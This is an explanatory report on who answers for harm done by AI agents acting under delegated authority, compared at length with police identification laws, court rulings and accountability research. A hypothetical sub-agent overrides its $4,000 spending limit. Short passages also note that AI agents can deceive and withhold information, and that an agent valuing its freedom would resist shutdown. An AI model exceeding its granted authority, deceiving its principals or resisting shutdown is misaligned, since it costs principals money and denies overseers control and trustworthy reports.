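# Tracing responsibility when AI agents act under layered delegated authority

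## What is layered delegation, and why does it make responsibility hard to trace?

In layered delegation, a party acting for someone else passes part of its task and authority to another party, which may do the same. For instance, a client hires a law firm, and the firm sends a local lawyer to the hearing. The practice is old and courts know how to deal with it, largely because everyone in the chain has traditionally been a person or organisation that a claimant can sue. Software now fills some of these roles. When it does harm, the injured person may not know which program acted, who sent it or who has to pay.

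### AI agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone by taking actions such as buying, messaging or changing files. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) compares a plain language model to a copilot because it produces content on request, and an AI agent to an autopilot because it makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision, using tools such as search engines and spreadsheets. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks in two sentences for two weeks in Bora Bora and has a fully paid itinerary within the hour.

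An AI agent can also pass part of its task to another AI agent, called a sub-agent. AutoGPT, an early and rudimentary AI agent that Kolt discusses, could start further AI agents to help with its task. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish an orchestrator that directs its own sub-agents from peers of equal standing that pass tasks between them. They also insist that delegation must transfer responsibility and authority as well as divide up the work. In practice, the handover is usually a message that describes the job and perhaps gives a spending limit and a means of payment, but includes little else of what the sender knew.

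Several parties can be involved in what an AI agent does. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent product. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular AI agent. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and an intermediate principal holds authority from someone else and passes part of it on. Responsibility is easier to trace when one company is developer, operator and principal at once, but more often the roles are split. *AI Agents are not ready*, a critique based on US agency law, argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an AI agent's behaviour, and that this breaks the two-party model of principal and agent on which the law is based.

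In its proposal for identifying autonomous agents, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an AI agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a temporary right to act. For example, a payment agent could belong to one company for years and act for a different customer every minute.

### The conference booking

Suppose a company organising a conference lets a planning agent spend $10,000. The planner gives a travel vendor's agent $4,000 for hotels. The vendor's agent starts a payment sub-agent, which commits $6,500 on a non-refundable booking. The company is the first principal and operates the planner. The vendor is an intermediate principal and operates both its agent and the payment sub-agent. The developers of the underlying models may be other companies. The delegation chain is the series of grants of authority from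 the company to the payment sub-agent.

The booking is $2,500 over the vendor's hotel budget but $3,500 under the company's whole budget. Anyone who checks it only against the company's original grant will find nothing wrong. The overspend shows up one link further down the delegation chain, in a message between two firms' software.

The same booking could have come about in several ways. The planner may have written "around $4,000" and left the vendor's agent to guess how far over that it could go. The vendor's agent may have copied the dates and the number of rooms but left out the limit. Or the payment sub-agent may have received the limit and overridden it because only one hotel had enough rooms. The hotel sees only a booking on its system and a company that denies agreeing to pay that much.

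Longer chains make the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current AI agents comply with most requests that do not trip a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding near the top of a chain can reach the bottom without any agent questioning it. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, describes a related problem in which a grant often loses some of its conditions as it moves between systems, and the receiving system acts on what is left.

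*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between AI agents, describes a case similar to the conference booking. An agent delegates sourcing to a broker agent, which delegates the booking to a carrier agent. The breach of authority happens three links down, in a chain with no merchant of record (the business that legally makes the sale) and no way to raise a dispute. These arguments are based on how such systems work and don't show how often real chains fail in this way.

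### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible?" runs four questions together.

| Question | In the conference booking | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The payment sub-agent, or rather one running copy of it | An identifier, and a record that ties the booking to that copy |
| On whose authority? | The vendor's agent's, which came from the planner, which had it from the company | The grants that make up the delegation chain |
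| Did it stay within that authority? | No, if the $4,000 limit reached it; arguable if the limit got lost | The terms of each grant, set against the booking |
| Who must answer for it? | The company, the vendor or a developer, unless the hotel absorbs the loss | Contracts and the general law |

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open, though it is easy to treat one answer as if it settled another. The hotel might learn exactly which program made the booking without learning whether anyone had approved $6,500 or who has to pay. A court might find that the payment sub-agent broke its limit but that the company still has to pay. The company might recover its money from the vendor without anyone establishing which copy of the payment software was running.

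Computer security already separates two of these matters. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing one reveals little about the other. Knowing which software is making a request hardly helps a service decide whether to allow it, and a service can confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning the name of the person who gave it. Flanagan adds that even "which software?" is ambiguous, because engineers have not always distinguished a piece of software from a particular instance of it. For example, a thousand customers may be running the same payment program at once.

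Authority also differs from capability. Bucci and Lu define capability as what a system can do and authority as the legitimate right to do it, and they say a system without proper controls will act up to the limit of its capability. If the vendor's agent gave the payment sub-agent a card with a $10,000 ceiling, nothing technical would stop the sub-agent from spending $6,500, even though nobody had given it the right to do so.

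The usual safeguard is scope narrowing, the rule that each grant in a chain may reduce but never enlarge the authority received. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) states it for a whole network of users, agents, sub-agents and tools: authority must stay contained along every link. In the conference chain the limits have to run

$10,000 ≥ $4,000 ≥ the payment sub-agent's limit,

so a commitment of $6,500 breaks the rule wherever in the vendor's systems the mistake arose. A computer can check this only if the terms of each grant travel with it, which is the job of delegation credentials.

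### What the law means by authority

Agency law addresses some of the same questions in older terms, but it also aims to protect outsiders who deal with an agent. The standard summary of U.S. agency law is the Restatement, which judges consult although no legislature enacted it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

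An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the action. Instructions seldom cover everything, so authority often depends on whether the agent interpreted them reasonably. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who, one afternoon, tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, given the urgency and the boss's silence about price. The payment sub-agent has a weaker claim to authority if the $4,000 limit was passed on to it, because its instructions then did address the amount.

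Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains. If the company had told the hotel to accept any booking from its travel vendor, the company might have to honour the $6,500 booking despite its private limit of $4,000. An assurance from the payment sub-agent alone would not help the hotel, because it did not come from the company.

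DeMott's *Ratification* describes ratification as a principal's one-sided expression of assent to an earlier act that the agent had no authority to perform. The principal is then in the same position as if the agent had been authorized from the start. If the company sees the hotel and confirms the rooms, it cannot later use the $4,000 limit to get out of the booking. Without apparent authority or ratification, an act beyond the agent's powers generally does not bind the principal.

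These definitions fit software poorly. Actual authority depends on what the agent believed, and Kolt writes that saying what an AI agent believes is both challenging and controversial. Agency also requires the agent's consent, and Desai and Riedl deny that software can enter a consensual relationship.

### Why responsibility must end with a person or an organisation

AI agents are not legal persons, so they cannot owe legal duties or pay damages. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between. In this legal sense, the agent in the conference case is the vendor, if anyone is, and the payment sub-agent is the vendor's tool.

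The tool's acts still have legal effects. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides for "electronic agents" and that the contracts they sign can be binding. Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still make arguments about causation and foreseeability.

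Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have gone further and banned AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola (2026) argue in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that such bans are premature. When a highly autonomous agent does harm, they argue, it may be hard to prove that any particular human or company was at fault, and an AI system with its own legal duties and assets might respond to penalties. They concede that personhood could also weaken human accountability. Their argument has little force at present in the conference booking example, because the payment sub-agent owns nothing and the hotel could not collect any money from a judgment against it.

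English law starts from the same premise. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a legal statement on harm from AI in July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce reasoned that AI systems have no legal personality, so the law must allocate responsibility among the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. It also accepted that where nobody is at fault and no stricter rule applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means the victim bears the loss.

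Because an AI agent is not a legal person, outsiders also lose a protection they have against human agents. Desai and Riedl explain that an agent who does not identify the principal, or hides that there is one, becomes a party to the contract, so the third party can demand performance from the agent. A payment sub-agent cannot be a party to the contract, so the hotel must find the vendor or the company. Which of them pays depends on the rules about subagents and on vicarious liability (legal responsibility for someone else's wrong).

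### Policing as a comparison

Police forces have had a version of this problem for much longer. An officer (here, any police or federal law enforcement officer) uses powers delegated by a government. The officer uses them on strangers, who did not choose the officer and may see only a uniform. The officer may also have ties to several bodies at once. A body can deputize a person, often another body's officer, which gives that person the legal powers of its own officers. Under mutual aid, one police agency sends officers to help another. Someone injured by a borrowed officer faces much the same questions as the hotel: who the officer was, who sent them, whether they had the power to do what they did, and who pays.

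Punishment is the clearest limit to the likeness between an AI agent and an officer. An officer can lose a job, pay damages or go to prison, and has good reason to avoid all three. Kolt doubts that fines, prison or disgrace can deter an AI agent that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Making an agent value these things might backfire, because an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. An officer also has their own legal duties, which a superior's order does not automatically cancel. Software has no legal duties, so a court can deal with a breach only by attributing it to someone else.

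A badge number identifies one person, who will still be the same person at a later hearing. A payment sub-agent can be harder to identify afterward because its operator can copy it a thousand times, change its instructions overnight, or delete it once the booking is complete.

Software is in some respects easier to govern than human agents. Desai and Riedl argue that engineers can require a program to report to its principal, with little room to disobey, and can build systems that show a third party who the principal is and how far the authority goes. With human agents, the law mostly has to rely on good behaviour and fear of liability. Kolt agrees that AI agents can keep detailed records automatically, but warns that they can already deceive people and withhold information. That is a reason to build such checks into the surrounding systems rather than trust the agent's own account. The hotel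 can also refuse to deal with software that does not identify its principal, whereas a driver at a roadside stop cannot turn the officer away.

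## What must a police officer show the public, and who can enforce it?

A driver who cannot turn an officer away may want to know who the officer is. Whether officers must identify themselves depends on their employer, the occasion and sometimes what they are wearing. An identification rule has to specify what the officer displays (a name, a number, an agency), when the duty applies, which officers it covers or excuses, and what happens to an officer who ignores it. The consequences matter most to someone with a complaint, but the main federal statute doesn't specify any.

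Three U.S. laws give quite different answers. In January 2021, Congress added section 723 to Title 10 of the United States Code, the title on the armed forces, after officers showing neither their names nor their agencies policed protests in Washington the previous summer. California enacted the No Vigilantes Act and the No Secret Police Act on 20 September 2025, after masked federal immigration officers carried out raids in Los Angeles.

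| | Section 723 | No Vigilantes Act | No Secret Police Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be visible | Name or unique identifier, plus employer; for soldiers helping civilian police, only the armed force | Agency, plus a name or badge number or both | The face |
| When | Civil disturbances; military support to civilian police | Planned arrests and detentions; crowd control | Whenever the officer is performing duties |
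| Who | Armed forces, including the National Guard; federal officers at civil disturbances | Officers out of uniform, including federal ones | Local, federal and out-of-state officers, but not California's own state officers |
| Penalty | None in the section | Misdemeanour, if wilful and knowing | Infraction or misdemeanour |

### Section 723 and the missing remedy

The original text, reproduced in govinfo's *Support of Federal authorities in response to civil disturbances*, applies only while soldiers or federal officers are supporting federal authorities in response to a civil disturbance. It does not cover an immigration officer arresting someone at a workplace. Where it does apply, each person must display an identifier that singles them out, so a squad number shared by thirty people would not be enough. They must also display the name of the armed force, federal entity or other organisation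 that employs them. A protester can therefore learn who employs a soldier, but not who is giving the orders. For example, a Guard member lent to the U.S. Park Police would have to display the Guard's name but not the Park Police's.

In December 2025 Congress added a second duty, requiring members of the armed forces who support civilian law enforcement agencies to display the name of their armed force (Counsel Stack, *Support of civil authorities*). This duty is broader in one way, because it requires no civil disturbance and is not limited to federal agencies, so it covers a soldier who helps city police patrol a railway station. But the soldier has to show only the branch, so someone the soldier injured would learn that the Army was involved and would still have to identify which soldier was responsible.

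Both duties have exceptions for people who do not wear a uniform or other distinguishing clothing or equipment in their regular work, and for people whose regular work is undercover. Because the exceptions depend on regular work, an officer who normally wears a uniform cannot avoid the duties by wearing plain clothes for a day.

The section contains no fine, complaint procedure or right to sue, and the 2025 amendment did not add one. A private lawsuit under it would probably fail. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court has let people sue under a federal statute only where Congress meant to create a private remedy, and there is little sign of that here. That leaves enforcement to the wearer's superiors and to any member of Congress who chooses to ask questions. A protester suing over excessive force could mention the missing badge but, without the identification it should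 have provided, would first have to find out whom to sue.

### California's rule for officers out of uniform

The No Vigilantes Act starts from the opposite group. Section 723 excuses people who regularly work without a uniform, whereas the identification duty in section 10 of the California act applies only to officers who are not in uniform. (An older California law already requires the state's uniformed officers to wear a name or number.) The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sets out the details in the opinion published as FindLaw's *United States of America v. State of California*. The duty arises in "active and planned operations" to arrest or detain someone and in deployments for crowd control, so an unplanned street stop would seem to fall outside it. The act then excuses:

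- officers engaged in undercover operations or investigative activities;
- plainclothes officers of certain state agencies, such as the corrections department, and of their federal equivalents;
- officers whose protective equipment prevents the display;
- officers dealing with an emergency, such as imminent danger, an escaping suspect or the destruction of evidence;
- SWAT and other tactical teams doing tactical work;
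- officers guarding politicians, judges or other dignitaries, where a badge would compromise the protection.

These exceptions are wide. "Investigative activities" could describe much of what a plainclothes officer does, and a tactical team in body armour might qualify under two or three exceptions. Even if the courts had let California apply the act to federal officers, some of the masked officers on a typical raid could lawfully have shown nothing.

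A safe harbour in the act also weakens the criminal penalty. Section 10 does not apply to an agency or its officers if the agency publishes a written policy requiring all its sworn personnel to display their agency and a name or badge number, with only narrow exemptions. If an officer in such an agency hides the badge during an arrest, the officer may face discipline for breaking the policy, but a prosecutor cannot bring a charge under section 10. The threat of prosecution seems intended mainly to push agencies to write a rule and enforce it themselves. The Ninth Circuit read the same provisions as forcing federal agencies to choose between adopting a policy on California's terms and, in many cases, leaving their officers open to prosecution by the state.

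### The mask ban

With some exceptions, the No Secret Police Act forbids officers to wear a covering that hides their facial identity while they work. It also requires agencies to publish a policy on face coverings. An officer can comply with either this act or the No Vigilantes Act while breaking the other. For example, a masked officer with a badge number on the chest would satisfy the No Vigilantes Act but break the No Secret Police Act.

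The two rules also help different people. A face is useful to someone who already knows the officer, or who has a photograph and a way to search with it. A bystander can't identify an officer from a badge number alone, but the officer's agency can use it to find the personnel file.

According to Welty's *Federal Court Enjoins California's Law Prohibiting Federal Law Enforcement Officers from Wearing*, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency at the centre of the dispute, apparently permits masks but does not require them. Supporters argue that masks protect officers from harassment and doxxing, the publication of private details such as a home address. Opponents say masks make misconduct harder to punish and frighten the public.

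### What the courts did with the California and New York laws

The federal government sued California in November 2025. The Department of Justice argued in *Justice Department Files Complaint Challenging California Mask Ban and Identification Requirements* that both laws unlawfully regulated federal officers, discriminated against them, and endangered them when they already faced harassment, doxxing and violence. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of California*, the government added in a later motion that the restrictions would make sensitive operations less effective. California answered that it was using its ordinary power to protect public safety, and that any effect on federal officers was incidental. It had agreed not to enforce either law against them until the court ruled, so the judges had to decide without seeing how the rules worked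 in practice.

On 9 February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, blocked the mask ban and let the identification duty stand. Snyder did not think the mask ban interfered much with federal work. No federal agency required masks, and Welty reports that Snyder thought the burden on officers was no greater than that on judges, politicians and celebrities. The ban failed because it covered federal and local officers but not California's state officers. California argued that most of its state agencies are specialised and have little to do with the public, but Snyder pointed to the Highway Patrol. The identification duty did not have this flaw. Snyder regarded it as neutral and generally applicable, according to the Daily Journal's *California can't ban federal officers from wearing masks, judge says*.

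Governor Gavin Newsom welcomed the ruling as a clear win, saying in a statement carried by MyNewsLA, "No badge and no name mean no accountability." Ten days after the ruling, on 19 February, the Ninth Circuit temporarily stopped California from applying the identification duty to federal officers, and on 22 April it extended that order for the length of the appeal. The state's lawyers had argued that the duty treated all officers alike and that states may apply general laws to federal officers. The panel unanimously rejected this argument, and CALO News' *California ICE Identification Lawsuit* notes that the panel included appointees of both Donald Trump and Barack Obama. *Appeals Court Blocks ICE ID Requirement as California Mask Ban Remains on* (McMorris, 2026) reports another unanimous ruling against the state on 14 October.

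New York passed its own mask ban and identification requirement in a budget bill, and both took effect in June 2026. On 3 August, Judge Mae D'Agostino blocked the state from applying them to federal officers. According to ABC News' *Judge rules New York can’t ban federal agents from wearing face coverings* (2026), she accepted that the state appeared "well-intentioned in its pursuit of transparent policing", but held that the federal government would probably win on constitutional grounds, whatever the policy's merits.

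In mid-November Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either of its laws against federal officers (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*). The ruling blocked the identification duty, which Snyder had let stand in February. After the Ninth Circuit's decisions, a district judge seems to have had little choice.

The lawsuit concerned only federal officers, so California's city and county police must still follow both laws. Courts elsewhere may rule differently on federal officers, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning does not bind federal courts in New York, or in Connecticut and Colorado, where the Justice Department has brought similar cases. In Colorado, the department sued Denver over a city ordinance on masks and identification (Stoddard, 2026, *DOJ sues Denver over ordinance banning masks for federal law enforcement officers*).

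### Why even a small burden was too much

These rulings rest on intergovernmental immunity, a doctrine that U.S. courts derive from the Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law. Under the doctrine, a state may not discriminate against the federal government or regulate it directly. Snyder's February ruling on masks relied on the rule against discrimination, while the Ninth Circuit's rulings relied on the rule against direct regulation. The state could cure the discrimination by extending the mask ban to the Highway Patrol, but a direct regulation of federal officers is invalid even if the state's own officers must obey it too.

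The Ninth Circuit drew heavily on *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), in which Maryland had prosecuted a Post Office driver for driving a mail truck without a state licence. The Supreme Court held that a state could not require federal employees to have qualifications beyond those the federal government considered sufficient, though it suggested that they might still have to obey general rules, such as how to turn at a street corner. The Ninth Circuit considered California's badge requirement similar to Maryland's licence requirement, because a federal officer with full federal authority to make an arrest would also have had to meet the state's terms to avoid committing a state crime.

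Snyder had found that the government had not shown that the identification duty would interfere enough with federal operations. The Ninth Circuit said the degree of interference was the wrong question. Degree can matter when a state regulates private companies that work for the federal government, because such a law affects the government only through the company. A law addressed to federal officers doing federal work regulates the government directly, so there is no indirect effect to measure. The court therefore allowed no exception for trivial burdens and treated as irrelevant whether hiding a name was essential to any operation. It also repeated an earlier holding that such a law is invalid "even if it is no more restrictive than federal law". On that reasoning, California could not enforce an exact copy of section 723 against the officers whom section 723 already covers.

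California also asked the court to weigh public safety. The judges declined because they thought a probable breach of the Constitution settled the balance by itself. McMorris reports critics' complaint that the court never seriously weighed public safety. The critics are right, but their objection applies more to the doctrine than to these three judges. The strict rule has a practical advantage. If the degree of interference mattered, judges would have to work out how much each state's badge requirement hampered each federal agency, and an officer who followed a suspect from California into Nevada might have to change badges at the border. But under the strict rule, a state's residents cannot obtain even an inexpensive, harmless safeguard through their own legislature.

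The Ninth Circuit contrasted the identification duty, which applies only to law enforcement, with rules about things that any ordinary citizen could do. That distinction is less clear for masks than for badges, because anyone can wear a mask in the street. North Carolina generally forbids wearing one on public property and roads, with an exemption for some occupations, and Welty found no appellate case on how that law applies to police. The outcome of prosecuting a federal officer under such a general law might depend on the facts of the case. In an earlier decision, the Ninth Circuit had asked whether an officer's conduct was "necessary and proper under the circumstances", a test it refused to apply to the No Vigilantes Act.

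Congress could change this, either by agreeing to state regulation or by writing a wider rule. In February 2026 Welty thought a bill to ban masks for immigration officers was unlikely to pass. Federal agencies can also bind their own staff. A federal regulation already requires immigration officers who make an arrest to identify themselves as immigration officers as soon as practical and safe, but not to give a name or number. So a person detained by a masked officer may leave with neither, and have little to put in a complaint or give to a lawyer.

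### Names, numbers and the German approach

California's act let each officer choose between showing a name and showing a badge number, a choice that much of the argument about safety overlooks. An injured person can put a name straight into a complaint, but someone with a grudge can use it to look for the officer's house. A number gives the officer's family more protection, but the agency has to record who held it on the day in question, keep the record, and produce it when a complaint comes in. If the agency refuses, the complainant can't identify the defendant from the number alone.

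Names are not always unique either, since two officers called Garcia may work the same shift. A number is unique within an agency, but different agencies can issue the same number, so the employer's name has to appear beside it. Section 723 (at civil disturbances) and the No Vigilantes Act both require this.

The federal government's warnings about doxxing are a much weaker objection to making officers display a number than to making them display a name. They are a stronger objection to the mask ban, because a photograph of an officer's uncovered face can be used to find the officer's name. The Ninth Circuit did not need to weigh these differences because, in its view, the identification duty failed no matter how small the burden.

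In *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint by two football supporters that riot police had struck and pepper-sprayed them after a match in Munich in 2007. The officers' helmets showed their squad but no name or individual number. Prosecutors investigated and closed the case without charging anyone.

The court could not establish that the police had mistreated the two men, and found no violation on that point. But Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, also obliges states to investigate credible complaints properly, and the court found that Germany had not done so. It said that states which deploy masked officers should require them to wear a distinctive mark, such as a number, so that investigators can find and question them later while they stay anonymous to the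 public. The missing numbers were not a violation on their own, but they made the investigation harder, and the authorities did not do enough to make up for this. For instance, they relied on excerpts of the police video instead of securing and analysing the original.

On this approach a mask is acceptable if the officer also displays a number, which is nearly the reverse of California's mask ban. Unlike section 723, it also attaches a consequence to a missing number. If investigators cannot tell helmeted officers apart and do too little to overcome that, the state itself is in breach and may owe compensation, even if nobody learns which officer used the truncheon. The remedy is slow, since the judgment came ten years after the match. Germany also had no equivalent of intergovernmental immunity to invoke. The officers worked for Bavaria, but the Convention binds Germany as a whole, and Germany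 had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

German states are responsible for most policing, and their rules on badges differ. Brandenburg requires uniformed officers to wear a name badge, or an identifying code instead when they deploy in closed units such as riot squads. Officers challenged the law as an invasion of their privacy, but the Federal Administrative Court rejected the challenge in 2019. The court reasoned that identification makes police work more transparent and offences by officers easier to solve. It also saw a benefit for the police, because when investigators can identify the officer who broke the rules, they can leave the rest of the squad alone.

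## Does identifying officers make them more accountable?

The German court expected visible identification to make offences by officers easier to solve. Supporters of badge rules often also claim that officers behave better if they know they can be identified later. There is good evidence for the first claim, at least at large protests. The evidence for the second is indirect and mixed, but a badge rule could be worth having even if it didn't change officers' behaviour at all.

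### Complaints that end in "Officer Unidentified"

The clearest figures come from New York, where the Civilian Complaint Review Board, an independent city agency, investigates complaints against the New York Police Department. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the board received more than 750 complaints, of which 321 fell within its jurisdiction. It fully investigated 226 of these, meaning an investigator interviewed the complainant or alleged victim. According to the board's *2020 NYC Protests*, it closed 59 of the 226 (26%) because it could not identify the officers, compared with a rate of 10% for its other complaints from 2020.

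One complaint can contain several allegations, and investigators may identify the officer who made an arrest but not the one who swung a baton. The gap is wider when counted by allegation. The board closed 609 protest allegations (43%) as "Officer Unidentified", compared with 11% of the year's other allegations.

Some complaints against unidentified officers may have lacked merit. Of the 167 protest complaints that the board closed on other grounds, it upheld at least part of 88, or 53%. If the board had identified the officers in the remaining 59 cases and upheld complaints at the same rate, about 31 more would have succeeded. This rough estimate is probably high, because cases in which nobody can name the officer are also likely to have less video and fewer witnesses.

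Some officers hid their identities on purpose. The board upheld 31 allegations that officers had covered their shields (the NYPD's word for badges) or refused to give a name or number. Many had covered the numbers with mourning bands. At a candlelight vigil in Brooklyn, a woman asked an officer to uncover her shield number, and the officer walked away. The woman could describe the officer's race, height and build, but that wasn't enough for investigators to identify her.

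In other cases the number was visible but belonged to a different officer. Body-camera footage from a protest in the Bronx showed riot helmets and shields with clearly printed numbers. Investigators interviewed the officers with those numbers, and NYPD records confirmed that they had been elsewhere in the city. Other officers had been using their equipment, and nobody had recorded who had it. In Manhattan, a witness photographed the licence plate of a police van driving through a crowd. Investigators traced the van to a precinct, but the NYPD had kept no log of who took it out. For a protest outside a Brooklyn station house, the department produced a 59-page roster that was mostly illegible.

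Hidden badges therefore can't explain all of the difference between 26% and 10%. Officers are harder to identify in any large crowd, and in 2020 many wore masks because of the pandemic. The board's figures do not separate these causes from the mourning bands and the missing paperwork.

Officers could sometimes be identified by video instead of by badge. A sergeant who struck a newspaper photographer with a baton and pushed him to the ground told investigators that he was not the man in the footage. The board concluded that he was, and that he had lied to avoid identification. But this depended on another reporter happening to film the incident.

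In Germany, investigations into police officers' use of force seldom reach court. Using official statistics for 2019, Singelnstein (2021) reports that prosecutors dropped 94% of these investigations for lack of sufficient grounds and sought a conviction in 2%, compared with 24% for criminal investigations of all kinds. The statistics do not show how many cases failed because nobody could identify the officer. Prosecutors may also have dropped cases because the force was lawful, the evidence was weak, or they believed the officer over the complainant.

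Singelnstein leads KviAPol, a research project on unlawful police violence in Germany. *Gewalt im Amt* (Abdul-Rahman, Espín Grau and colleagues, 2023) reports the project's main study, a survey of more than 3,300 people who said they had experienced excessive force. The survey could include people who never filed a complaint and so are missing from official statistics. But the respondents chose to take part, so their answers can't be used to estimate how often identification fails across all encounters with the police. The New York figures are better for that purpose.

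### Suing an officer called John Doe

A complaints board can investigate an officer without knowing their name, but a court can only begin a case that way, not finish it. In the United States, someone who believes a local officer violated their constitutional rights usually sues under section 1983, a federal statute from 1871. A claimant who doesn't know the officer's name can sue "Officer John Doe" and try to learn the name through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and answers. If that succeeds, the claimant amends the complaint to name the officer.

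Time limits can defeat a claim against an officer whom the claimant cannot yet name. Section 1983 contains no limit of its own, so courts borrow each state's limit for personal injury claims, which is three years in New York and two in California. Suing "John Doe" does not extend the deadline for naming the real officer. If the claimant learns the name after the deadline, it is too late to amend the complaint unless the amendment "relates back", meaning that the court treats it as made when the case began. Under the federal rules, a court can allow this if the officer knew or should have known that the claimant would have sued them but for "a mistake concerning the proper party's identity".

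In *Barrow v. Wethersfield Police Department* (1995), the federal appeals court that covers New York and Connecticut held that not knowing a name is not a mistake. Barrow had sued a Connecticut police department, alleging that officers beat him during an arrest, but he named the individual officers only after the time limit for suing had passed. The claims against them failed without any court deciding whether the beating happened. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree with *Barrow*. The odd result is that a claimant who sues the wrong Officer Garcia may be able to correct the error, while one who admits to not knowing the name may not.

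State law can relax the rule. New York allows a placeholder if the claimant made diligent efforts to learn the name before the deadline, and federal courts there can apply the state's rule. California gives claimants extra time to find and serve a Doe defendant. But a claimant who waits for a complaints board to identify the officer risks missing the deadline, because the New York board spent about two years on its protest cases. A legible number could save much of that time, because the claimant's lawyer would only need to ask the city who held it.

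### Does anonymity make people behave worse?

The idea that people behave worse when nobody can identify them goes back to Gustave Le Bon's 1895 book on crowds, according to *Deindividuation* (Vilanova, Beria and colleagues, 2017). Psychologists later used the term deindividuation for a state in which group members stop seeing themselves as individuals and lose some of their inner restraint.

In a 1969 experiment, Philip Zimbardo asked groups of four people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Half the groups wore lab coats and masks in a dim room, and nobody used their names. The other groups wore large name tags. The masked participants gave longer shocks. Only the participants with name tags adjusted the length of the shocks to how pleasant the stranger had seemed in an earlier interview.

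Zimbardo repeated the experiment with Belgian soldiers, who are a closer match for police officers, and got the opposite result. The anonymous soldiers gave shorter shocks than the identifiable ones.

Postmes and Spears pooled 60 studies in a 1998 meta-analysis to try to explain such conflicting findings. On average, anonymity and similar conditions had only a small effect on whether people broke social norms (a correlation of about 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the results varied widely. The group's own norms mattered more. Anonymous people tended to do what the people around them seemed to expect, good or bad.

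A later experiment by Postmes and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, shows the pattern. Groups brainstormed ways to help a hospital struggling to meet its patients' needs. Some had unknowingly been exposed to ideas about efficiency, others to ideas about friendliness and helpfulness. The anonymous groups proposed solutions that matched those ideas, but the effect disappeared when members were not anonymous. The title of a recent field experiment, *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, suggests that identification can even backfire.

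If riot squads work the same way, hiding badges would do the most damage in a squad that already tolerates violence, and much less in a disciplined one. A badge rule would then matter most where supervision is worst. This extrapolates from laboratory participants, who had no weapons, no commander and no reason to fear prosecution.

Silke's *Deindividuation, anonymity and violence* (2003) examined 500 assaults in Northern Ireland. Attackers wore disguises in 206 of them. The disguised attackers inflicted more serious injuries, attacked more people at the scene, committed more vandalism and were more likely to threaten their victims afterward.

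These associations don't show that the disguises caused the violence, because someone planning a severe attack has more reason to bring a mask. The assaults probably come from the research behind *An investigation into paramilitary vigilantism in Northern Ireland*, which collected data on 500 vigilante incidents over thirty months from 1994. If so, most of the attackers belonged to or worked with armed groups that used beatings as punishment, and they clearly differ from an officer whose employer issues an unnumbered helmet.

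### What body cameras can and can't tell us

The most rigorous evidence on whether monitoring changes police behaviour concerns body-worn cameras. For *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without. They compared the two groups over about seven months, using police and complaint records.

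The cameras made little measurable difference. They increased uses of force by an estimated 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245. Complaints rose by an estimated 57 per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which is also compatible with no effect.

The trial may have missed a real effect. About a third of calls drew officers from both groups, so officers without cameras often worked in view of a colleague's camera. Bystanders with phones may also have made officers feel watched already. Yokum and colleagues checked for both problems and found no change in either group's record after the cameras arrived, and no effect on the use of force at night, when fewer other cameras could record what happened.

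Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and found a similar result for force. Officers with cameras used force 6.8% less, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Complaints fell by 16.6%, but Lum and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers were treating people better or people were just complaining less.

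These camera results should count only a little against badge rules, which are supposed to remove officers' anonymity. Washington's uniformed officers wore badges whether or not they had a camera, so the trial tested what recording adds when an officer is already identifiable. Cameras also point outward, so they show the wearer's colleagues better than the wearer.

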